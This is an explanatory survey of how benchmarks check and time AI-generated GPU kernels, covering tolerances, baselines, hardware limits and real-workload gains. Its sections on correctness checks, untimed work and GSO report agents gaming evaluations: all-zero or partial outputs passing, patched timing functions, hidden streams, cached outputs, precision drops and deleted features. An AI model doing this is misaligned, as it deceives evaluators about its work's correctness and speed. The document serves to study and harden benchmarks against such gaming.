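Softmax outputs sum to 1 across each row, and KernelBench's softmax task has rows of 393,216 elements, so most correct outputs are close to zero. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal found that an output of all zeros passes the correctness check on 4 of the first 60 Level 1 tasks with 16-bit numbers: softmax, two kinds of normalisation, and finding the minimum along an axis. With the stricter tolerance for 32-bit numbers, it still passes on softmax and one of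 the normalisations. Enlarging tasks to get more reliable timings, as version 0.1 of KernelBench did, can make this worse.

Two kernels in the researchers' results had benefited from it. One, with a measured speedup of 283, wrote only 0.3% of its output. They investigated it because no kernel could be that much faster at an operation limited by memory bandwidth. The other split each row into pieces of 1,024 elements and applied softmax to each piece separately, so each piece added up to 1 and the whole row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its speedup of 1.741 was plausible, and it stood as the researchers' best result for two days. KernelBench's separate check for cheating missed both kernels because it looks for calls to existing libraries, which neither kernel made.

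Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert_F}{\lVert y \rVert_F} < 0.02$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared elements. A kernel that returns zeros has a relative error of 1, however small the correct values are. The researchers also require the largest single error to be less than 5% of the largest correct value. They add tests of how much of the output the kernel has written and whether the output has known properties, such as softmax rows that add up to 1.

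They write that any one of their proposed checks would catch both faulty kernels, but checking the amount of output written would miss the kernel that worked in pieces, because that kernel filled the whole row. Only the other checks would catch it.

Benchmark designers can also avoid the problem when they write the tasks. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 tasks, and in the first version of one, the largest output was 0.0125, just above the tolerance. After they changed the starting values, the largest output of every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

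Stricter checks can wrongly reject correct kernels. Three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140% because the researchers had not reset the random seed before building each model, which gave the kernels and the reference different weights. The researchers recommend running a handwritten kernel that is known to work through the whole harness. Doing this revealed four of the ten measurement errors they found in their own work.

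The four hidden tests in *KernelBench-Verified* would not catch a softmax that returns zeros. Multiplying the inputs by 3 only raises the largest correct output from about 0.000004 to 0.000008, which is still far below the paper's tolerance of 0.001. A harness therefore needs to measure relative error as well as vary the inputs, because the two catch different mistakes.

Lowering the fixed tolerance isn't a good substitute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that rounding differences between a correct kernel and PyTorch can reach about 0.0006 after several operations, so they chose 0.001. When they tried 0.0001, the share of Claude Opus 4.7's Level 1 kernels that passed fell from 95% to 71%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 83%. They attribute the failures to harmless rounding in long sums. If they are right, the stricter limit mainly rejected correct kernels because of how they add numbers.

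### Kernels that switch to lower precision

A tolerance loose enough to allow harmless rounding also lets through kernels that save time by calculating less precisely. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant digits, so converting a number to it can change the value by up to 0.4%. If the correct output is 100, a tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of about 1, and a result of 99.6 passes. A kernel that uses bfloat16 can read half as much data as a 32-bit one and use the GPU's faster matrix units.

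Saba, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CuTeGen*, inspected kernels by hand to find out how often this happens. They ran their own system, CuTeGen, and an earlier one, CudaForge, with GPT-5 on tasks from Levels 1 and 2. CudaForge had lowered the precision in 24% of cases and CuTeGen in none. After the researchers excluded these kernels from their speed results, CudaForge's kernels were faster than PyTorch on 45 tasks and CuTeGen's on 76.

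Saba and colleagues are inconsistent about what the 24% refers to. In the text, it is a share of the cases with a reported speedup, but in the description of the results table, it is a share of all tasks. The figure could therefore mean about 14 kernels or about 50, out of the 209 tasks they count (KernelBench's first two levels have 200). They also judged a competing system by a rule they had built into their own, CuTeGen, whose prompts include an instruction to preserve precision.

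*CudaForge* (2025) defines a correct kernel as one whose outputs are identical to PyTorch's on all test cases. Read literally, this would rule out most changes in precision. KernelBench's check only requires the outputs to be close, and Ouyang and colleagues chose a generous tolerance partly to allow such changes. CudaForge's kernels may therefore have followed the benchmark's rules.

Whether lower precision is acceptable depends on the use. Many neural networks run well with 16-bit numbers, but someone who replaces one 32-bit operation in a larger program may not expect its accuracy to fall. Saba and colleagues warn that the loss can make results less reliable without any visible error. A benchmark can settle this by stating the required precision in the task, although enforcing it may still require reading the code. Rounding a value to TF32 or to the 16-bit format FP16 changes it by up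 to about 0.05%. That is close to the harmless differences that Zhang and colleagues want to allow, so no single tolerance reliably separates those differences from a drop in precision.

### Tests that a model can anticipate

Once a test suite is public, a kernel can pass it and still be wrong. In each of the four hidden versions of the ReLU task, the input numbers are all positive or all negative. A kernel could check the first number, return the input unchanged if it is positive, and otherwise run a real ReLU. It would pass all four tests and skip the ReLU computation on the inputs used for timing. A test that mixes positive and negative numbers would catch it, and the optional random inputs in KernelBench's version 0.1 include several such mixtures. But a wrong kernel could also be written to pass any other fixed list of tests, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

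The risk is greater when a model can revise its code. If the harness reports which hidden test failed, the model can add a special case for that test instead of fixing the error. Zhang and colleagues gave no feedback in their experiments, so their results don't show how well the four tests would catch errors if a model could try repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues suggest generating new tests for each kernel, though they haven't tried it. A language model would read the code, look for assumptions such as "all inputs are positive", and write inputs that violate them.

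Some evidence suggests that tests written by language models find more errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), cited in *KernelBench-Verified*, used such tests and estimated that KernelBench overstated correctness on Level 1 by 31%. Zhu and colleagues also warned that the reference's answer could leak through memory, and that KernelBench had no tests for arrays whose elements aren't stored next to each other. The 31% estimate applies to the kernels and benchmark version they examined in 2025, so it can't be used to correct current scores.

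Having a model write tests should also be safer than having it decide whether a kernel is correct. In the robust-kbench paper, Lange and colleagues used language models to screen kernels before running them. With tuned prompts, the models correctly identified compilation errors in 82% of cases, memory errors in 80% and numerical errors in 73%, though each set had only 30 kernels. Such screening is useful for deciding which kernels to run first, but a judge with these error rates would reject many correct ones. If the model writes a test instead, the harness still compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's, so a mistaken suspicion usually wastes only computing time, provided the new input is one the task is meant to handle.

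A wrong kernel would still pass if the tests missed one of its assumptions. Generated tests would also make scores harder to compare, because each kernel would be tested on different inputs and a better test writer could lower a model's score even if the model's code stayed the same. A benchmark could reduce this problem by saving every generated test and running all kernels for the same task, including earlier ones, on the whole collection.

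## How speed is timed and what it is compared with

After a kernel passes the output check, the harness times it and divides the baseline's time by the kernel's time to get the speedup. Timing errors usually change the speedup by a few percent, although they can change it much more for very short kernels. The choice of baseline can change it severalfold.

### Timing a run on the GPU

The CPU starts a kernel by placing it in a queue, then carries on without waiting for the GPU to finish. A program that reads the CPU's clock immediately afterwards measures only the time needed to queue the kernel. According to PyTorch's *CUDA semantics*, a program should either wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock or use CUDA events, which are markers in the same queue as the kernels. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker, and the difference between two recorded times is the running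 time of the work between them.

The first run of a kernel is often far slower than the rest. In an example from Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, a batch of matrix multiplications took 2,775.5 microseconds the first time and 22.4 the second, mainly because the first call had to load kernels from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. Harnesses therefore do a few warm-up runs before they start timing.

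Ouyang and colleagues timed KernelBench with events and found that the standard deviation over 100 runs was always below 3% of the mean. The runs agreed closely, but averaging them can't remove an error that affects them all in the same way.

### Launches, caches and clock speeds

One such error comes from the time it takes to launch a kernel. Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company, explains that events time a kernel accurately only if there is no gap between the kernel and the events on either side. If the queue is empty, the GPU records the first event immediately and then waits for the CPU to launch the kernel, and this wait is included in the measured time. In a 2019 presentation, NVIDIA reported an average launch time of 2.70 microseconds. PyTorch and the Python code around a kernel add to this time.

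Suppose the CPU takes 5 microseconds to launch each kernel, the baseline kernel runs for 4 microseconds, and the generated kernel does the same work in 2.

| What the harness times | Baseline | Generated kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run separately, starting with an empty queue | 9 µs | 7 µs | 1.29 |
| 100 runs launched back to back, average per run | 5 µs | 5 µs | 1.00 |
| Only the work on the GPU | 4 µs | 2 µs | 2.00 |

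In the second row, the GPU finishes each kernel before the CPU can launch the next, so the launches determine the measured time and the twofold gain disappears. If the kernels took 400 and 200 microseconds instead, the three methods would give speedups of 1.98, 2.00 and 2.00.

Version 0.1 of KernelBench enlarged many tasks for this reason. A harness can also record many launches as a CUDA graph, which the CPU then submits with a single command. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* describes a harness that does this to spread the launch overhead over many runs. But a program that launches such a short kernel one at a time still has the full overhead on each launch, so the lower speedups are more realistic for it.

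Repeated runs on the same input can also make a kernel look too fast. Mao explains in *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement* that the input may still be in the GPU's shared cache from the previous run, whereas a real program would often have to fetch it from main memory. The error doesn't necessarily cancel out when the harness divides the baseline's time by the kernel's. For example, fusing operations avoids writing intermediate results to main memory and reading them back, so it helps less if those results stay in the cache anyway.

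Researchers disagree about how best to clear the cache between timed runs. NVIDIA's benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) writes zeros over 256 MB of memory before every timed run. Sul and Ré (2026) found in *ThunderKittens 2.0* that explicit clearing noticeably increased the measured times. They instead rotate through several sets of inputs, so that each set pushes the previous one out of the cache.

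A GPU also lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot or draws too much power. For weeks, Sul and Ré couldn't explain why matrix kernels from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library ran 100 to 150 trillion operations per second faster than their own when timed with the library's profiler. They then discovered that the profiler rounded the inputs to whole numbers by default. Whole-number inputs make fewer of the GPU's transistors switch, so the GPU draws less power and is less likely to slow down.

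Sul and Ré now give every kernel identical inputs and make 500 warm-up runs, so that power use settles before timing starts. Lin and colleagues fix the clock at 1,500 MHz, which makes results easier to reproduce but can hide the advantage of a kernel that draws less power. NVIDIA's benchmarking library discards measurements when it detects overheating, according to the company's *Benchmarking Guidelines*.

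In Sul and Ré's experience, such choices can change results by up to 10%. A difference that large can change fast_1 substantially when many speedups are close to 1.

### Work that the timer misses

A GPU can process several queues, called streams, at once, but a pair of events normally times only one of them. If a program moves its work to another stream, the timer may record almost no time, even though the output is ready when the harness checks it.

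Lin and colleagues had AI agents repeatedly improve code for their benchmark's tasks. Automatic checks and a language-model judge flagged 14.5% of the submissions for exploiting the harness. The most common problem, in 6.4% of submissions, was a switch to lower precision, but most of the others affected the timing:

- 3.3% replaced timing functions with versions that reported shorter times,
- 2.5% moved work to a stream that the harness didn't time, and
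- 1.6% saved the output during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs.

In one case, a kernel did its work while the program was recording a CUDA graph, so the output array contained the correct answer. But the recorded graph was empty and took almost no time to replay. Other submissions returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the harness compared it with the reference.

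To prevent this, the harness forbids additional streams, checks that the timing functions are the originals, and gives each run a fresh copy of the inputs at a new memory address. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on streams may also keep some legitimate kernels from matching a baseline produced by torch.compile, but they expect little effect on large language-model kernels.

### Which version of PyTorch to beat

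PyTorch can run the same program at very different speeds, depending on its settings. In February 2025, Ouyang and colleagues compared one set of generated kernels with eager mode and several configurations of torch.compile. The table shows fast_1 on KernelBench Level 2, which contains sequences of operations, for two models that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Baseline | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
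|---|---|---|
| PyTorch eager | 36% | 24% |
| torch.compile, default | 37% | 19% |
| torch.compile, CUDA graphs backend | 52% | 37% |
| torch.compile, maximum autotuning | 29% | 8% |
| torch.compile, reduced overhead | 28% | 8% |

o1's score ranges from 8% to 37%, although its kernels are the same in every row. The comparison also leaves out the time torch.compile takes to compile a program, which matters if the program runs only briefly.

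Precision can make an even larger difference. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, multiplying two 10,240-by-10,240 matrices on an A100 takes 0.11 seconds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 0.016 seconds in TF32, about a seventh of the time. The largest error rises from 0.0031 to 0.1747, while the average magnitude of the outputs is about 81. PyTorch has left TF32 off by default for matrix multiplications since version 1.12, but it is on for convolutions, according to MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*.

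A generated program that calls cuBLAS in TF32 mode therefore has an advantage that many users could get by changing one PyTorch setting.

### GPT-5.5 against a faster baseline

In *KernelBench-Verified*, by researchers at Meta and Stanford, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88 because of the TF32 baseline and the hidden input tests. None of the seven models reached a mean speedup of 1 on any level.

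On Level 2, where many tasks include a large matrix multiplication, the new baseline lowered GPT-5.5's mean from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it slightly further, to 0.85. On Level 1, the hidden tests had already lowered the mean to 1.17, and the new baseline lowered it to 0.90.

The two changes mostly affected different tasks. The new baseline at least halved the speedup of one or more models on 59 of the 250 tasks, 37 of them in Level 2. A kernel failed the hidden tests on only six of those 59 tasks.

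Zhang and colleagues used eager mode for the baseline, partly because torch.compile doesn't work on every program. They expect torch.compile would have been harder to beat on Levels 2 and 3, which would make 0.88 a generous result. But the comparison may be too harsh in another way, because it penalises models for passing operations to cuBLAS. The researchers acknowledge this penalty but consider it an intended feature of a realistic benchmark.

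PyTorch uses cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, so a generated program that calls the same function should be about as fast. It would be much slower only if the baseline used TF32 and the generated program didn't. Zhang and colleagues say they substituted a new baseline timing, which suggests that they kept the original timings of the generated programs. If so, the same multiplication would get a speedup of only 0.15 in PyTorch's example.

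One of their case studies fits this explanation. The task is a matrix multiplication followed by several simpler operations, which GPT-5.5 fused into one kernel while leaving the multiplication to cuBLAS. The result had a speedup of only 0.21, meaning it took almost five times as long as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication, which took about 0.8 of the baseline's 0.95 milliseconds and left little for fusion to save. That would explain a small improvement, but not a slowdown. More likely, the new program's multiplication ran without TF32. If so, changing one setting could make some of these programs much faster, and 0.88 understates what the models can do.

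The researchers also asked the models for new kernels in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format. Matrix multiplications in BF16 use the GPU's fast matrix units by default, so the TF32 setting gives neither side an advantage. The table shows the results for Level 2.

| Model | Speedup, 32-bit with TF32 baseline | Correct | Speedup, BF16 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 99.0% | 1.63 | 84.5% |
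| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 96.9% | 1.24 | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 99.0% | 1.19 | 77.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.62 | 96.9% | 1.10 | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.57 | 94.8% | 1.08 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.62 | 95.9% | 0.98 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 94.8% | 0.81 | 60.8% |

Five of the seven models now beat PyTorch on average. This may be partly because matrix multiplication takes less time in BF16, so the time fusion saves on memory traffic is a larger share of the total. Some of the increase in average speedup could also come from averaging over fewer tasks, because only correct kernels are counted. This matters most for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved only 38.1% of the tasks in BF16. GPT-5.5 still solved most of them, so its speedup of 1.63 is good evidence that it can beat eager PyTorch on this kind of task. Its BF16 speedup was smaller on full architectures, at 1.12,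 and its kernels were slower than PyTorch on single operations, at 0.90.

### Measuring the distance to the hardware limit

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by comparing the code's running time with the shortest time the hardware allows. Lin and colleagues do this for 235 tasks from 124 AI models, including language, image and audio models. A program calculates this shortest time as in the matrix example at the start, counting only the bytes a fully fused version would have to move.

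If T_limit is this minimum time, T_b the baseline's time and T_k the generated kernel's time, the score is

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{limit}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{limit}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{limit}})}$$

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline, 1 if it reaches the limit, and 0 if its answer is wrong. The final score is the average over all tasks.

| Hardware limit | Generated kernel | Speedup | Share of the gap closed | Score |
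|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µs | 50 µs | 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10 µs | 50 µs | 2 | 56% | 0.69 |
| 10 µs | 20 µs | 5 | 89% | 0.90 |

The first kernel can't get any faster, while the third still takes twice the minimum time despite its much larger speedup. In Lin and colleagues' results, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation (0.10) with a kernel's distance from the limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum time.

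The researchers also report that their score has a correlation of 0.98 with the share of the gap between PyTorch and the limit that the code closes, while speedup has a correlation of 0.81 with that share. This is weak support for the score, because the score depends only on that share when PyTorch is the baseline. Their agents' median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap.

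The limit is fixed for a given GPU, but the baseline in the formula can change. Lin and colleagues use the fastest solutions their agents have found as the baseline and plan to replace them as better ones appear. An unchanged kernel could then get a lower score in a later release.

The calculated limit can also differ from the true minimum. Real kernels may be unable to reach it, for example because the GPU slows down to save power. The calculation uses only the shapes of the arrays, so a kernel can legitimately beat the limit by exploiting patterns in the data, as in KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task. Lin and colleagues investigate any kernel that beats the limit, in case either the kernel or the calculation is wrong.

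*SOLAR* (2026), which describes the program that calculates the limits, applies it to KernelBench. By geometric mean, PyTorch eager takes 4.3 times the minimum time on Level 1, 21.6 times on Level 2 and 54.6 times on Level 3. A kernel twice as fast as PyTorch eager on a typical Level 3 task would therefore still take about 27 times the minimum. However, much of that gap may be impossible to close, because the minimum assumes near-perfect fusion of an entire neural network.

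### The same kernels on other GPUs

Kernels that are fast on one GPU may be slow on another, even when the baseline runs on the same hardware. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 176 tasks in 15 categories, including activation functions, matrix multiplication and fused operations. It compared five ways of generating Triton kernels, including specially trained models, a general-purpose Claude model and agents that revise their code. It then timed the correct kernels on six NVIDIA GPUs and timed PyTorch eager again on each.

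The ratio of a kernel's highest speedup across the GPUs to its lowest had a median of 2.15 and a maximum of 21.4. On the A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on the L20. A model's fast_1 score on one GPU is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

Wang and colleagues point out that none of the five methods used information about the target GPU. Without it, a model has to choose how large a block of data each group of threads should process, even though the best size depends on the GPU's memory and processors. The results therefore don't show how well a model would do if it were given this information or could time its code on the target GPU. The researchers suggest automatically adjusting settings such as block size for each GPU once a kernel is correct.

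Across all correct kernels, the median speedup was 1.0008. With so many speedups near 1, small timing errors could change which kernels count as faster than PyTorch.

*KernelBenchX* also includes a case where average speedup fell as a system improved. Over three rounds of revision, an agent called GEAK raised its share of correct kernels from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speedup of those kernels fell from 1.58 to 1.44. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to newly repaired kernels, which averaged 1.16 after the first revision, compared with 1.58 for kernels that were already correct.

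### Memory as a cost

A faster kernel may also need more memory, which speedup doesn't show. A kernel that runs twice as fast but needs three times as much memory may be useless on a nearly full GPU. *KernelBench-Verified* measures the most GPU memory a program reserves during one run. GPT-5.5's programs used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of Level 1 tasks but on only 36% of Level 3 tasks.

Fusion can save both time and memory. GPT-5.5's fast GELU kernel used 48% as much memory as PyTorch because it didn't store the intermediate results. In contrast, Gemini 3 Flash rearranged a network's weights in advance so that its program wouldn't have to do it on each run. That program used 1.81 times as much memory as PyTorch and ran at 0.26 times the speed, though the TF32 setting may explain some of the slowdown.

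Lower memory use doesn't necessarily make a program faster. The measurement covers how much memory a program reserves, while speed depends more on how much data it moves. In a compute-bound program, removing intermediate arrays saves memory but hardly any time. A kernel that does this could still help someone fit a larger network on the same GPU, but fast_1 and the average speedup don't count the memory saved.

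## From a faster kernel to a faster program

A kernel is usually one of many steps in a program, so predicting how much faster the whole program will run requires both an accurate kernel speedup and the share of the running time that the old kernel took.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds, and one kernel accounts for 20 of them. A new kernel that is twice as fast saves 10 milliseconds, for a program speedup of 1.11. Even a kernel that took no time would leave 80 milliseconds of other work, so the program's speedup can't exceed 1.25.

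The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a kernel takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times faster, the rest of the program still takes 1 − f and the kernel now takes f/s. The program's speedup is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 - f + f/s}$$

KernelBench measures s but not f. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal profiled seven workloads on A100 GPUs to find f. They treated matrix multiplications in cuBLAS, convolutions in cuDNN (NVIDIA's library for neural networks) and FlashAttention as already optimal. They counted operations such as normalisation, softmax, sums and table lookups as replaceable.

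The table applies Amdahl's law to their profiles, using the median speedup of 1.235 from GPT-5.6's 22 successful kernels. The last column shows the limit if the replaceable operations took no time. DLRM is a recommendation model, and ResNet-50 recognises images.

| Workload | Already optimal | Replaceable | Program speedup at 1.235 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.017 | 1.10 |
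| Qwen 14B, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 1.032 | 1.19 |
| Qwen 14B, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 1.033 | 1.20 |
| DLRM, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 1.087 | 1.72 |
| ResNet-50, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | 1.096 | 1.86 |
| ResNet-50, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | 1.118 | 2.24 |
| DLRM, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 1.125 | 2.39 |

The gains range from 1.7% to 12.5%, and even these estimates are optimistic because only 22 of GPT-5.6's 56 kernels beat the baseline. A sensible user would keep the original code for the other operations, so Agarwal and colleagues multiply the expected saving by the share of kernels that beat the baseline.

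They also wrote 12 new tasks in KernelBench's format to check whether that share holds for recommendation models. Generated kernels were faster on 5 of them, with a median speedup of 1.552. The largest speedup, 6.9, came from a kernel that did eight table lookups at once and wrote the combined result directly. From these figures, the researchers project that generated kernels would cut DLRM's inference time by 8.6%. But a single lookup kernel takes 37.4% of that time, so the real saving depends heavily on whether a model can speed up that kernel.

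### Why transformers gain so little

Transformers, the networks behind language models, have the smallest replaceable share, because cuBLAS and FlashAttention take 80% to 86% of the time during inference. The share is smaller in the larger model, where matrix multiplications take even more of the time. In that 70-billion-parameter model, four cuBLAS kernels take 82.8% of the time.

Training offers no more room for speedup. The optimiser step, which updates the model's parameters, takes a further 18.2% of the time. For 14.7 billion parameters, it has to move 88 gigabytes, which should take about 59 milliseconds at the bandwidth a real program can reach. It took 56 milliseconds when measured, so a faster kernel would save almost no time.

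Agarwal and colleagues conclude that generated kernels could realistically speed up transformers by roughly 1%. Their table gives higher figures, 1.3% to 2.5%, because they apply the results from the recommendation tasks to every workload. The same calculation with the KernelBench results gives 0.6% to 1.2%.

All these estimates assume that nobody can improve on the library operations. The researchers' results cast some doubt on this, since GPT-5.6's 22 successful kernels include three convolutions, which the profiles classify as already optimal. If the four cuBLAS kernels, which take up most of the 70-billion-parameter model's running time, became 5% faster, the model would run 4.1% faster. That is more than twice the gain from speeding up all its replaceable operations by the median amount.

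Each profile also uses a single batch size and input shape. A smaller batch can make a matrix multiplication memory-bound, which changes each operation's share of the running time.

### Human patches as the baseline

A more direct approach is to put the generated code into real software and time the result. Several benchmarks do this with tasks from public repositories (the shared files and history of a software project). In each task, an agent gets the version of the software from before a programmer sped it up and tries to make it faster. The programmer's change, or patch, is the baseline. Amdahl's law also limits the speedup from the patch, so a small gain by the agent can still be a good result if the patch achieved no more.

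*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collected 102 such tasks from 10 codebases, including the data library Pandas and llama.cpp, which runs language models. The agent receives the code and a performance test. Its patch succeeds if the output is correct and the program runs at least 95% as fast as it does with the human patch.

Each task has several performance tests, and Shetty and colleagues combine their speedups with a harmonic mean, which is the number of tests divided by the sum of 1/speedup. In their example, a patch has speedups of 0.1 and 1,000. The geometric mean is 10, although the patch makes one test ten times slower. The harmonic mean is 0.2. However, a patch can still pass with uneven results. If it runs one test at half the speed of the human version and a second test at 1,000 times the speed of the human version, the harmonic mean is 1.0.

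In May 2025, every model succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks in one attempt. Claude 4.0 wrote correct patches for 70% of the tasks, but most of them weren't fast enough. Low-level code was especially difficult. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini succeeded on 21.4% of the tasks that involved only Python and 4.0% of the others. Claude Opus 4.5 later became the first model to reach 25%, according to a winter 2025 update from GSO. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

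The output tests missed many shortcuts. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks. Some saved results between calls, and others deleted features of the software. Most of these patches were too slow to reach the 95% threshold, but 1% to 5% of attempts were hacks at that threshold, according to *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*. The GSO leaderboard now has a second score that penalizes detected hacks.

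*SWE-Perf* (2025) and *SWE-fficiency* (2025) also compare models with human experts. SWE-Perf takes its tasks from code changes that produced a measurable speedup, and it found a large gap between the two. SWE-fficiency covers a broader set of Python libraries and reports how close an agent comes to the expert's improvement. If a programmer doubles a program's speed and an agent makes it 1.8 times as fast, GSO counts the agent's patch as a failure, but SWE-fficiency credits it with most of the gain.

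### Generated code inside GPU software

GSO runs its tasks on CPUs. Three other benchmarks test changes to GPU software: *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). All three take their tasks from merged pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers have accepted. Many of the tasks come from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models to users.

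| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ISO-Bench* | 39 from vLLM, 15 from SGLang | No more than 5% worse than the human patch, and aimed at the right bottleneck | 46.2% on vLLM, 86.7% on SGLang |
| *RealisticTritonBench* | 31 from PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang | Passes unit tests, keeps the language model's accuracy, and reaches 98% of the human patch's speed | 25.8% |
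| *SWE-GPU-Bench* | 417 from 30 repositories | Passes the pull request's tests | 58.3% |

*ISO-Bench* measures either throughput, the amount of work a program completes per second, or the time until a user receives the first token of a response. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compares the agent's patch with the human one and judges whether it addresses the right bottleneck. Without this second step, an agent could sometimes succeed by doing nothing, because if the human patch improved the program by only 4%, the original code would already be within the 5% margin.

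Nangia and colleagues tested four combinations of agent software and model, using models from 2025.

| Agent software | Model | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRAE | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 80.0% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 20.5% | 80.0% |
| TRAE | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 86.7% |

The combination of model and agent software that did best on vLLM did worst on SGLang. On vLLM, the other three combinations most often found the right bottleneck but failed to match the human patch's speed. On SGLang, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 4 of the 15 tasks in Claude Code and 12 in TRAE, so the agent software mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

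One patch from TRAE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human speedup for the Bamba-9B model but lowered the model's accuracy from 32% to 0%. The patch had replaced variable array dimensions with fixed ones, which made the output meaningless. Gemini's comparison flagged the patch for changing unrelated code, and an accuracy test confirmed the error. Nangia and colleagues hadn't checked Gemini's judgments against those of human reviewers.

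*RealisticTritonBench* includes accuracy in its success criterion. The agent writes a Triton kernel, and the harness puts it into the original software and uses it to run a complete language model. A separate program measures how long the first token and each later token take. If a kernel moves its work to another GPU stream, as some did in Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the measured time still includes that work.

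The models passed all the unit tests on an average of 43.2% of tasks but met every condition on only 18.7%. More than half of the kernels that passed the unit tests therefore left the language model less accurate or slower than it was with the human-written kernel. Qwen3.5 solved the most tasks, 8 of 31, while GPT-5.4 solved 5. Models succeeded more often when they could modify an existing Triton kernel. On the 11 tasks that required a new one, the average success rate was 5.5%.

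Huang and colleagues describe one kernel that passed its unit tests but lowered a model's score on mathematics problems. The kernel split a long sum among threads that added their results in no fixed order, and it rounded the partial sums differently from the human-written version. The resulting errors were tiny but built up over dozens of layers and thousands of generated tokens. No fixed tolerance for a single kernel could reliably catch this, because the acceptable error depends on the model that uses the kernel.

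*SWE-GPU-Bench* tests the newest models of the three benchmarks, but its main score doesn't measure speed. Its tasks include bug fixes and new features as well as optimisations. GPT-6-Astra passed the tests on 58.3% of tasks and GPT-6.1-Sol on 58.0%. Their code always compiled, whereas many older models failed at compilation. Running and revising the code helped considerably. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 55.3% of tasks as an agent, but only 24.3% in a single response, even with the relevant files supplied.

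A separate set of 39 tasks measures speed, but Chen and colleagues report results for only four older models. The most successful, GPT-5.1-Codex, passed the correctness tests on three tasks, with an average gain of 3.3%. The human patches gained 6.4% on average across all 39. These results are little guide to how well GPT-6-Astra would do, but they show how small a worthwhile improvement to mature GPU software can be.

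In one of the three tasks, the human patch gained 11.4% and GPT-5.1-Codex's gained 2.1%. Both divided the work among more threads. Before the timed loop started, the human version calculated where each piece of data belonged, while the model's version repeated this calculation inside the loop and made the CPU wait for the GPU. Part of the measured difference therefore arises because the timing excludes the human version's calculation. How much of the difference a user would notice depends on how often the surrounding program can reuse the calculation.

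### Generated kernels in production

Some companies report much larger gains. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that tries hundreds of versions of a kernel and uses test results and timings to guide its next attempts. On NVIDIA GPUs, its kernels raised the inference throughput of Andromeda, an advertising model, by more than 60%. The baseline was demanding because it already used torch.compile and vendor libraries. On MTIA, Meta's own AI chip, the agent's kernels raised the training throughput of an advertising model by more than 25%.

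By Amdahl's law, the 60% figure also gives a minimum for the share of the work that Meta replaced. A 60% rise in throughput cuts the time per request by 37.5%, so if the new kernels account for the whole gain, the operations they replaced must have taken at least 37.5% of the original time. The replaceable share is smaller than that in the transformers that Agarwal and colleagues profiled, but it is 58.2% in their recommendation model, which does a similar job to an advertising model. With that share, the new kernels would need to be about 2.8 times as fast as the old ones. That is well above the median speedup of 1.552 in the recommendation tasks, though Meta's agent also searched through many more versions.

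*KernelEvolve* (2025), a research paper on the same system, reports speedups of up to 17 times over PyTorch for individual kernels. It also describes a benefit that Amdahl's law doesn't cover, which is supplying kernels that a chip lacks. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare their input data. If a chip has no kernel for one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers, which adds network delays.

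For one production model, 99% of requests finished within 97 milliseconds in this arrangement. The team estimates that this would fall to about 73 milliseconds without the network delays. A kernel for the missing operation could therefore speed up the service even if the kernel ran no faster than the CPU code. The team also argues that small kernel improvements can save millions of dollars at Meta's scale, so even the 1% gain that Agarwal and colleagues estimate for transformers could be worthwhile for a company that runs enough of them.

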